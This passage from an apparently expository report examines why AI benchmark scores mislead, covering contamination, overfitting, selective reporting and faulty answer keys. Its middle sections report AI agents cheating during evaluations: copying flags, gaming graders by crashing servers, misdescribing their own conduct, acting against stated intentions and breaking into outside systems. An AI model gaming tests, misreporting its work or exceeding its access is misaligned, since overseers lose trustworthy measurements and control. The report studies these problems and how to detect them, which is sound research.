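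The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics as well as how to handle GSM8K. Even if such training explains the newer models' lead, it may also have made them better at mathematics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that newer models didn't get more out of the same computing power, but much weaker evidence that their higher GSM8K scores were undeserved.

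Searching the training data for leaked items doesn't detect this kind of preparation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. The check is a sensible precaution against contamination, but a training set could pass it and still consist entirely of the same kinds of task as the benchmark.

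In the extreme case, which Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, the items are new and private, but the training data covers their pattern so thoroughly that the model can answer without the reasoning they are meant to require. To test for it, they propose that the evaluator choose, before scoring, changes that shouldn't matter to someone with the ability, such as different names or numbers, and then report the scores on the original and altered items with their margins of error. They would treat a difference larger than chance as evidence of distributional contamination, but not as proof.

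### New items of the same design

Another way to look for overfitting is to write new items to the original test's specification. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers initially kept the set private.

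The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Annotators wrote problems with about the same numbers of steps, and the researchers discarded some to keep the answers similar in size. They also discarded any problem on which a second person, working independently, reached a different answer. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new test may be slightly easier.

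Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. For a model scoring about 80%, a difference of up to 3 points could be due to chance, but 8 points is well beyond that. The leading models of the time, from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both tests.

Even the overfitted models could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but dismissing the model altogether would have been a bigger mistake than believing the score.

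Leaked items explain only part of the drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models assigned the text a very high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data, yet the models showed almost no drop. One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral called Math-Shepherd, assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that scored each step of its reasoning, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that those scores passed on information about the correct solutions. For other models, they suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark or chosen the version that scored best on it. The study's results can't establish which of these happened.

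Equal scores on old and new items don't prove that the training data was clean, either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company removed test items from the training data of that model alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it is more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of them. Its score would then be accurate despite the leak, because it would have got the leaked items right anyway.

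Writing over a thousand matched problems is slow and expensive. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, proposed a cheaper method, in which a program makes a new test every six months from recently posted research papers. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps, or choose the passage that comes next. For a public benchmark with score $p$ and a new test in the same field with score $q$, their measure of overestimation is

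$$\frac{2(p - q)}{p + q}.$$

A model that scores 80% on a public mathematics benchmark and 60% on the new test would get 0.29 on this measure. But ordering sentences from a mathematics paper is a different task from solving mathematics problems, and may be harder. The measure can't distinguish an overfitted model from one that scores lower only because the new task is harder, a problem that GSM1k was designed to avoid.

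### Old items with changes

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For example, the runner's three 60-yard sprints three times a week might become Mira's four 80-yard sprints twice a week. The method is the same, but the answer changes from 540 to 640, so remembering the original answer doesn't help.

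Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing numbers affected scores more than changing names. Some models, such as Gemma2-9B, lost noticeably more than others, and GPT-4o lost almost nothing. The researchers mention contamination as one possible explanation, and suggest more broadly that current models don't reason logically but imitate steps from their training data.

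Part of their case is that each model's score varied a lot between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma2-9B's best result was over 12 points above its worst. Chance could produce a gap that large, because each version had only 100 problems. If a model had an 85% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its score would have a standard error of 3.6 points, and its best and worst results out of 50 would typically be about 16 points apart. The variation shows that the model makes mistakes on problems it can often solve, but so would a careless student who understood the method.

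The lower average score on altered problems is better evidence. Its main weakness is that all 25 models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the altered versions, most of the models' scores would have dropped together, as they did on ImageNet. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose similar ranges of numbers to prevent this. GPT-4o's score also hardly dropped, which suggests that the altered problems weren't much harder in general. The larger drops of other models therefore probably reflect some fitting to the originals.

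The study's best-known result is that scores fell by up to 65% when a problem included a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the runner's problem, this could be that two of his sprints are uphill. The drop shows a serious weakness, but it isn't clear evidence of overfitting, because the original problems didn't test the ability to ignore distractions. A model could do as well on new GSM8K-style problems as on the originals and still fail when such a statement is added. The result is better evidence that GSM8K is too narrow a measure of mathematical reasoning, which is an objection to its construct validity.

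Both studies tested models from 2024. By June of that year, the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, and models released since probably solve nearly all such problems. Finding a difference between their scores on old and new problems requires harder problems or larger changes to the existing ones.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) made a much larger change. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems in languages designed to be awkward, such as Whitespace, which consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the awkward languages, even when it could run its program and correct it up to five times.

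Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to unfamiliarity, since public code in these languages is hundreds to tens of thousands of times rarer than Python code. They acknowledge that the languages are also hard by design, and a fluent Python programmer might do badly in them too. The result counts against a claim that these models can program in any language from its manual. But it gives no reason to doubt that they can program in Python, so it doesn't show their Python scores were overfitted.

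### Publishing only the best score

Selection is harder to detect when it happens before anything is published. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's Arena Score. Companies have been able to test unreleased models there privately. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), this allows a company to test several variants, publish the one with the highest score and withdraw the rest.

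In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A model 50 points ahead of another should win about 57% of the votes between them. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several variants while the other developer submitted only one.

The arithmetic is the same as for the ten versions that each had a true accuracy of 80%. A developer who reports "83%, the best of ten" lets readers correct for luck. If she reports only "83%", they can't know that a correction is needed.

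Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the paper's conclusions, saying that they list only models that companies release and that new votes after the release soon remove any bias from choosing a lucky variant. This is a good answer about luck, provided enough new votes come in. In the example above, new items would bring the score of 83% back towards 80%.

Collecting new votes wouldn't correct for selection among variants that differ in ways voters care about. Suppose a company tries 20 variants with different tones and releases the most flattering one. If Arena voters like flattery, the variant will keep its high score however many people vote. The score then accurately measures how much Arena voters like the model, but a claim that it is the most capable model could still be wrong, because selecting for votes may have improved only its manner.

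### Developers who can see the test

A developer may have access to a benchmark that is hidden from the public. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch later said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

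Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI overfitted, or even that it used the problems during development. But a developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still gain an advantage from them, by using its scores to choose between versions of a model or by studying the problems to decide what other training data to collect.

Most of FrontierMath was therefore not a held-out set for OpenAI, although it was for competitors without access. People who read that the benchmark was private could easily have assumed that no developer had access. The separate set offers a way to check whether access affected the score. If a model does about as well on problems its developer couldn't see as on equally hard problems the developer could see, access probably made little difference. Before the disclosure, outsiders had no particular reason to ask for that comparison.

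### Test preparation and learning

A benchmark gain that carries over to new items is not overfitting, even if the developer cared only about the benchmark. The score is meant to predict how the model will do on new items, and in this case the prediction is correct. Similarly, a student who studies only to pass an exam may still learn the subject, and if she can solve problems she has never seen, her mark is good evidence of her ability.

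What counts as a new item depends on the developer's claim. Suppose special training raises a model's score on a benchmark of multiple-choice mathematics questions from 60% to 80%. Its score also rises from 60% to 76% on new questions of the same design, but only from 60% to 65% on equally hard questions without answer options. If the developer claims only that the model is better at multiple-choice questions of this kind, 16 of the 20 points are a real gain. If she claims that it is better at mathematics, the evidence supports a gain of about 5 points, and most of the rest comes from practice with the format.

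Bean and colleagues describe benchmark items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If the designers never define that set, people can disagree about whether a model is overfitted even when they agree on all its scores. In the contamination experiments with murder mysteries, for example, training on rewritten versions of some mysteries improved performance on others from the same benchmark. That is a real gain in solving mysteries of that design, but it would be overfitting if the claim were about reasoning in general and the gain did not extend beyond such mysteries.

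Practice with a format can also make a score more accurate. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same abilities at different stages of one model's training. For analogies, the ability appeared earlier in training when the model could choose between answers than when it had to produce one. A model that hasn't yet mastered a format may therefore be more capable than its score suggests, and practice would remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a specific output format, and they recommend testing separately whether models can produce it.

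This gives another possible reading of the MMLU results, in which older models knew many of the answers but were bad at multiple-choice questions. Their scores would then have been too low, and the newer models' scores more accurate. The scores still couldn't show which models knew more, because only some had practised. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. This requires training each model further, which outsiders often can't do with commercial systems. It also assumes that the practice teaches the format without teaching the subject, which would be nearly true of multiple-choice questions on unrelated topics but not of 600,000 mathematics problems.

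## Gamed: answers found or graders exploited during the test

Training contamination and overfitting happen before a test begins. An agent can also use its tools to earn marks improperly during the test, through what Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination and grader gaming.

### Finding the answer and exploiting the grader

Cybench is a benchmark of puzzles from past hacking competitions. In a typical puzzle, the agent has to break into a practice system and submit a secret string hidden there, called the flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards, and CAISI found agents that had looked one up and copied the flag, which is an example of solution contamination. The grader correctly accepted the flags, but the agents hadn't broken into anything.

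In CVE-Bench, the agent has to attack a server through a particular known software flaw. For some tasks, the grader checks only whether the server has stopped responding. Several models gamed this grader by overloading the server with a generic attack unrelated to the flaw, and so passed without learning anything about the intended solution.

Angulo and colleagues ask whether the act changed what the model knew about the answer or what the grader would do with it. That question separates these two cases cleanly but works less well on others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents assignments with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent enters a drawing competition and comes across the location of the hidden scoring rubric. Reading the rubric teaches the agent about the grader, not about how to draw. If it then submits a drawing that satisfies the rubric but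 ignores the brief, it has gamed the grader. If the drawing is good, the agent has still had improper help, which is closer to solution contamination.

A lucky guess is also hard to classify. An agent might guess a Cybench flag from the puzzle's wording and pass without doing the task, having learned nothing and left the grader alone. Grader gaming is the better label, because the weakness is that the grader accepts a bare string, and the fix is to choose strings that nobody could guess.

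### CAISI's review of past transcripts

CAISI had too many old transcripts for people to read, so it had language models review them, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes. Each model received a transcript, its original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Several models rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently led to a pass.

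| Benchmark | What the models did | Category | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the unit tests without a real fix | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Disabled the server without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

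These figures are lower bounds. The human check removed false alarms, but it couldn't recover cases that the reviewer models had missed.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. OpenAI's o4-mini gamed the unit tests in five runs, or 1% of its total, and the other four models never did. Taking 0.2% off every model's score would therefore lower four scores that needed no correction and correct o4-mini's by too little. On CVE-Bench the cases clustered by task instead, because a few of the 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found independently.

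Attempts to game the tests were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the unit tests, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the originals before grading. A failed attempt doesn't inflate a score, and may lower it if the agent wastes time it could have spent on the task.

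### AISI's study of newer models

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tests five newer models on the institute's own hidden-flag puzzles. Each puzzle has rules and a defined set of systems that the agent may attack. The institute counts a run as cheating if the agent breaks a rule or goes outside that set in search of a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut works.

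All five models did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), so each rate has a margin of error of roughly three points. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

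A language model monitor produced these counts by reading each run's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had identified. The monitor may still miss some cheating, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the transcripts, and it says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results. This review offers reassurance only about the kinds of cheating that reviewers know how to recognise.

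In one run, AISI had accidentally set up an unsolvable puzzle. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reward gaming contributed to the incident, according to Phan and colleagues.

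### Do more capable models cheat more?

AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that how developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats. Five models from two companies are too few to establish whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made coding tasks impossible to pass honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity to cheat.

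Among the nine newer agents that Phan and colleagues compared, however, the average cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Capability alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between models of about the same age. Most likely, greater capability gives a model more ways to cheat, and training largely determines how often it uses them.

Cheating could distort scores more over time even if models attempt it at a constant rate. If a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs and one attempt in 50 succeeds, it passes by cheating in 0.2% of runs. If half of the attempts succeed, it passes by cheating in 5% of runs. CAISI raises the possibility that more capable models will become better at finding new ways to cheat, and a constant rate of attempts wouldn't rule that out.

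How often agents cheat depends on the test as well as the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% on a set of research-engineering tasks. Small changes in wording can also affect the rate. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of a chess assignment to ask agents to demonstrate their ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs. A percentage from one set of tests is therefore a poor guide to how much cheating has affected another.

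### What models say about their own conduct

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged an action that AISI counted as cheating, it often described the action as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

The reasoning that models write while they work is only somewhat better evidence. The Decoder reports that in 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's cheating cases, the model had written no reasoning for the relevant action, because it determines when to write any. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of the violation. Reasoning that discusses a forbidden shortcut is a good reason to check what the agent did next, but the absence of such discussion is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

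A model's stated intention also isn't proof of what it did. In one of Phan and colleagues' assignments, a manager asks the agent to design a protein as a test of the agent's abilities. After the test rejected several of its designs, Claude Opus 5 found a file of a colleague's designs and wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, but opened the file in its next action. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have recorded that the model refused to use the file.

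### A label without an accusation

CAISI and AISI both use the word "cheating" without claiming that the model meant to deceive anyone. CAISI's reason is that a measurement fails when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended or understood.

The CVE-Bench cases show why this is sensible. When models disabled servers with generic attacks, CAISI's instructions didn't require them to use the specified flaw, so the models had arguably done what was asked. But their passes were not evidence that they could exploit the flaw, which the score was supposed to show. A pass from a model that knew the shortcut was forbidden would have been just as uninformative.

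Intent matters when the claim is about whether people can trust an agent with real work. *CheatBench* tests this. It counts attempts to cheat even if they fail, and its assignments make clear, in common-sense terms, that the user expects honest work. Phan and colleagues don't penalise an agent for exploring its files or stumbling on a clue, and count only what it does afterwards. A high cheating rate on *CheatBench* is a reason to supervise a model closely, but it doesn't show that the model's scores on other benchmarks are inflated, because those benchmarks may offer no opportunities to cheat.

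### How much a cheated pass inflates a score

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions. In the first set, the researchers did not mention cheating. In the second, they told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's files. In the third, they listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The rates below are calculated from their published counts, which exclude one model's faulty run under the second set.

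| | No rule | Standard rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Runs passed, with or without cheating | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Kouremetis and colleagues compare the last two rows in the first column and conclude that cheating inflated the average score by 15 points. They say it inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, since the model passed ten puzzles but only two without cheating.

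The other columns suggest that this greatly overstates the inflation. When the instructions forbade cheating, the models passed about as many puzzles as before and solved many more of them honestly. GPT-5.4 went from two honest passes to nine. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 puzzles, 11 of them with cheating. Under the standard rule, it passed 20 without cheating. The models had evidently cheated on many puzzles they could solve honestly. If 36.0% is roughly what they can do honestly, cheating added about five or six points to the average, and nothing to the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

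Counting only honest passes is also biased, because it treats every cheated pass as a failure when the model might have passed without cheating. Rerunning the puzzles with the shortcut closed or forbidden, as Kouremetis and colleagues did, gives a better estimate. Their estimate is still rough, because two honest runs of the same model can easily differ by four puzzles out of 23, and any cheating the reviewers missed would count as an honest pass.

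Kouremetis and colleagues' figure of 37.1% is far higher than CAISI's 0.3% on the same benchmark, partly because the two percentages use different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs. Calculated that way, Kouremetis and colleagues' rate is 15.4% (78 cheated passes in 506 runs), which is still about 50 times CAISI's.

Kouremetis and colleagues' results plausibly differ from CAISI's because they tested newer models and gave them dedicated web-search tools, whereas CAISI's agents had searched by writing their own commands. They also counted any pass that contained a sign of cheating, such as a search naming the competition, even if the search hadn't supplied the flag, while CAISI counted only passes that the cheating had produced. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may have included instructions against cheating, but this can't explain much of the gap with CAISI.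 Its old instructions didn't tell models not to look up Cybench flags, an omission that CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists among their faults.

Stein, Brown and colleagues used a standard closer to CAISI's in their audit, Meerkat. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, they attributed 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) to public walkthroughs or tampering with tests.

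### When the harness supplies the answer

A model can also benefit from a shortcut that it did nothing to find. Some leaderboards rank whole agents, so whoever enters a model also supplies the harness around it. Suppose the harness loads a file of notes before every task, and the notes contain the answers to some of the tasks. A reviewer who searches the transcript for suspicious conduct by the model will find none, because the harness supplied the answers and the model only followed its instructions.

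This can happen by accident. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a data leak that another team found while reviewing 21,730 agent runs for a public leaderboard. The leak was in a few-shot agent for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A few-shot agent has worked examples in its instructions. These are a normal part of elicitation, but if they come from the test itself, they give the model answers before it starts.

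Harness-level cheating of this kind is solution contamination, since it changes the information available to the model. A reviewer can detect it by finding where the answer first appears in the transcript. An answer that appears before the model's first action must have come from the task or the harness. If the harness fetches answers without recording that it did so, the reviewer also needs the harness's code.

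Running the same model in a different harness is a useful check, but a lower score there doesn't prove that the first harness leaked anything, because the first harness may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. But if the model does equally well in a plain harness with no access to the answers, the suspected leak can't have mattered much.

### How many transcripts to read

Agents can produce more text than evaluators can read. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use 100 million to a billion tokens per task. An evaluator who reads only a sample and finds no cheating still needs to know how much cheating the unread text could contain.

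Suppose a share $r$ of runs contain cheating and a reviewer catches a share $s$ of the cases she reads. If runs are independent, the probability that she finds nothing in $n$ transcripts is

$$(1 - rs)^n.$$

Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts an evaluator must review without finding a problem before ruling out a rate of 5% or more. Assuming that people catch 80% of problems and automated reviewers catch 50%, the answer is about 75 transcripts for people and 120 for automated reviewers. If 5% of transcripts had problems, the chance of finding none would be just below 5% in both cases. To rule out a rate as low as the 0.3% that CAISI found on Cybench, an automated reviewer with the same hit rate would need about 2,000 transcripts.

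The assumption of independence is optimistic. On CVE-Bench, cheating was concentrated in a few tasks with loopholes, so even a large sample of runs could show no cheating if it omitted those tasks. Sampling runs from every task reduces this risk.

It is also hard to know what share of cases a reviewer catches. Mohl and colleagues built automated reviewers for four kinds of flaw, including access to the answer, and compared them with human judgements on tasks not used in development. The automated reviewers found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people were unlikely to notice by reading transcripts at random. But they missed other problems, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. The people making the final judgements could see the automated reviewers' output, which may have increased the agreement between them.

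Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewer model missed brief signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a simple program that searched every transcript for phrases and commands that could indicate cheating. It raised many false alarms, since a command that reads a flag may be a legitimate part of an attack on the practice system. The reviewer model rechecked the matches in context, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The combination works because the program searches long transcripts as thoroughly as short ones, and the model can identify what a command was for.

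CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint guide with AISI and other evaluators on building such tools. Publishing the transcripts also helps. The maintainers of SWE-bench host records of leaderboard submissions, so when users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's version history, outsiders could check which results this had affected.

### Closing the loophole

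To prevent solution contamination, an evaluator has to keep the answer out of the agent's reach. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can install software but can visit only approved websites. CAISI also recommends deleting leftover files that reveal solutions, after finding a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open.

Blocking internet access also prevents agents from using it legitimately. CAISI saw them consult software documentation and look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography puzzles, as a human specialist might. Without these resources, a model may score lower than it would in practice, so lost shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in score after access is blocked. Some tests need open access to be realistic, and evaluators then have to rely on rules and review instead. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for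 evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI introduced after agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people outside their task.

An agent without internet access can still game a grader, for example by overloading a practice server. The remedy is to check more of the task's requirements, such as by running extra unit tests that the agent hasn't seen or confirming that an attack used the specified flaw. Graders can be very weak. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that an agent built to exploit scoring systems got perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of the eight benchmarks without solving a single task.

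Clear rules reduce both kinds of cheating and take almost no effort, but they don't replace either repair. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, eight of the 22 models still produced at least one cheated pass under the strict rule. Runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents searched the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't searched those files and systems without a rule did so under the strict rule.

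Rules can also forbid too much. CAISI once told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any information about the specified flaw, although human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. Its new rule allows agents to download the source code but not to look up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. CAISI also tells agents that they will fail if they disable the server by any means other than the specified flaw. Reviewers can then enforce the same rules that the agents received, and CAISI found that the clearer wording reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

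## Faulty tests and scores that are too low

A score can mislead even if the training data was clean and the model followed every rule. A wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or an overly strict grader can make a capable model look worse than it is. A score can also be too low because the testers ran the model badly or the model didn't try.

### How faulty items change a score

Suppose that on a share $e$ of a benchmark's items, the grader marks correct answers wrong. A model solves a share $p$ of the sound items and somehow passes a share $q$ of the faulty ones. Its score is

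$$S = (1-e)\,p + e\,q.$$

If 20% of the answers in the key are wrong and neither of two models ever matches a wrong answer, a model that solves 95% of the sound items scores 76%, and one that solves 70% scores 56%. The better model still comes first, but both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 20.

No model can score above $1-e$, or 80% here, without passing some faulty items, and one that scores 90% must have passed at least half of them. It may have guessed what the designers had in mind or made the same mistakes as they did, but it may also have seen the answer key, so a near-perfect score on a faulty test is suspicious in itself.

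A grader that accepts wrong or incomplete answers raises scores, especially for weak models, since strong ones would have passed anyway. Faults can also offset each other. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared the accuracy of ten models on flawed and sound multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was lower on questions that broke at least two rules of good question-writing and higher on contaminated ones, so a benchmark with both faults could produce a plausible average by accident.

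### Wrong answer keys

Evaluators can look for wrong answers in a key without solving the items themselves. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a method from educational testing on 114 models and nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. On a sound item, abler models should be right more often. If they are wrong more often, the key is probably at fault. The method describes the chance that model $m$ passes item $i$ as

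$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Very weak models pass at the rate $c_i$ and very strong ones at the rate $d_i$. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flagged the item if $d_i = 0$ fitted better.

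After comparing the judgements of several strong models, GPT-5.4 decided that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labelled as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The 95% is not fully independent evidence, because a mistake shared by the strong models would look like a wrong label.

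Land and Bikel then checked which models agreed with the wrong labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that developers use to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its 40 million training examples may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimised it for them, but it's impossible to tell which from the responses alone.

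Correcting an answer key can also provide evidence that a model didn't memorise it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) concerns tests in which a model has to identify the meaning of a word in a sentence. If a model had memorised the published labels, correcting them should lower its score on the items that changed. On 211 such items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5, which is good evidence that it wasn't simply repeating the old labels on those items.

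### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified grades each bug fix with unit tests that the model can't see. The original programmers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI had picked the ones that its o3 model didn't consistently solve across 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each. The engineers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

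In 35.5% of the audited problems, the unit tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests looks for a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others. Another 5.1% had other faults.

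The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. These were problems that o3 often failed, where over-strict tests should be most common. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. It could be higher, since an audit of failures will tend to miss tests that are too lenient.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. They examined 40 problems that none of five leading entries had solved and judged 14 of them invalid, a much lower share than OpenAI found among its 138. OpenAI's larger team may have caught more faults, but reviewers can also disagree about what a programmer should be able to infer from a vague description.

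OpenAI also found evidence of training contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

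This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the problems. But OpenAI doesn't report how many points that added to their scores, so its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible but unproven.

The two findings imply opposite errors in a score. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Its published score is 80%, but it has passed 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%. The published score would understate its result on the sound problems even if it had passed 31 problems from memory.

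Some of the unit tests are also too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human fixes that the projects had accepted. On average, the automated score was 24 points higher than a score based on the maintainers' decisions.

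Some of the rejections were only about code quality, which matters for a claim that a model writes acceptable code but not for a claim that it can fix bugs. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, whereas a human programmer usually would have one.

METR found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the sample is so small that the true rate could be close to 20%. The two studies also measured different things, since a test may be capable of rejecting a correct fix even if the particular fix it rejected was wrong.

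### SWE-bench Pro

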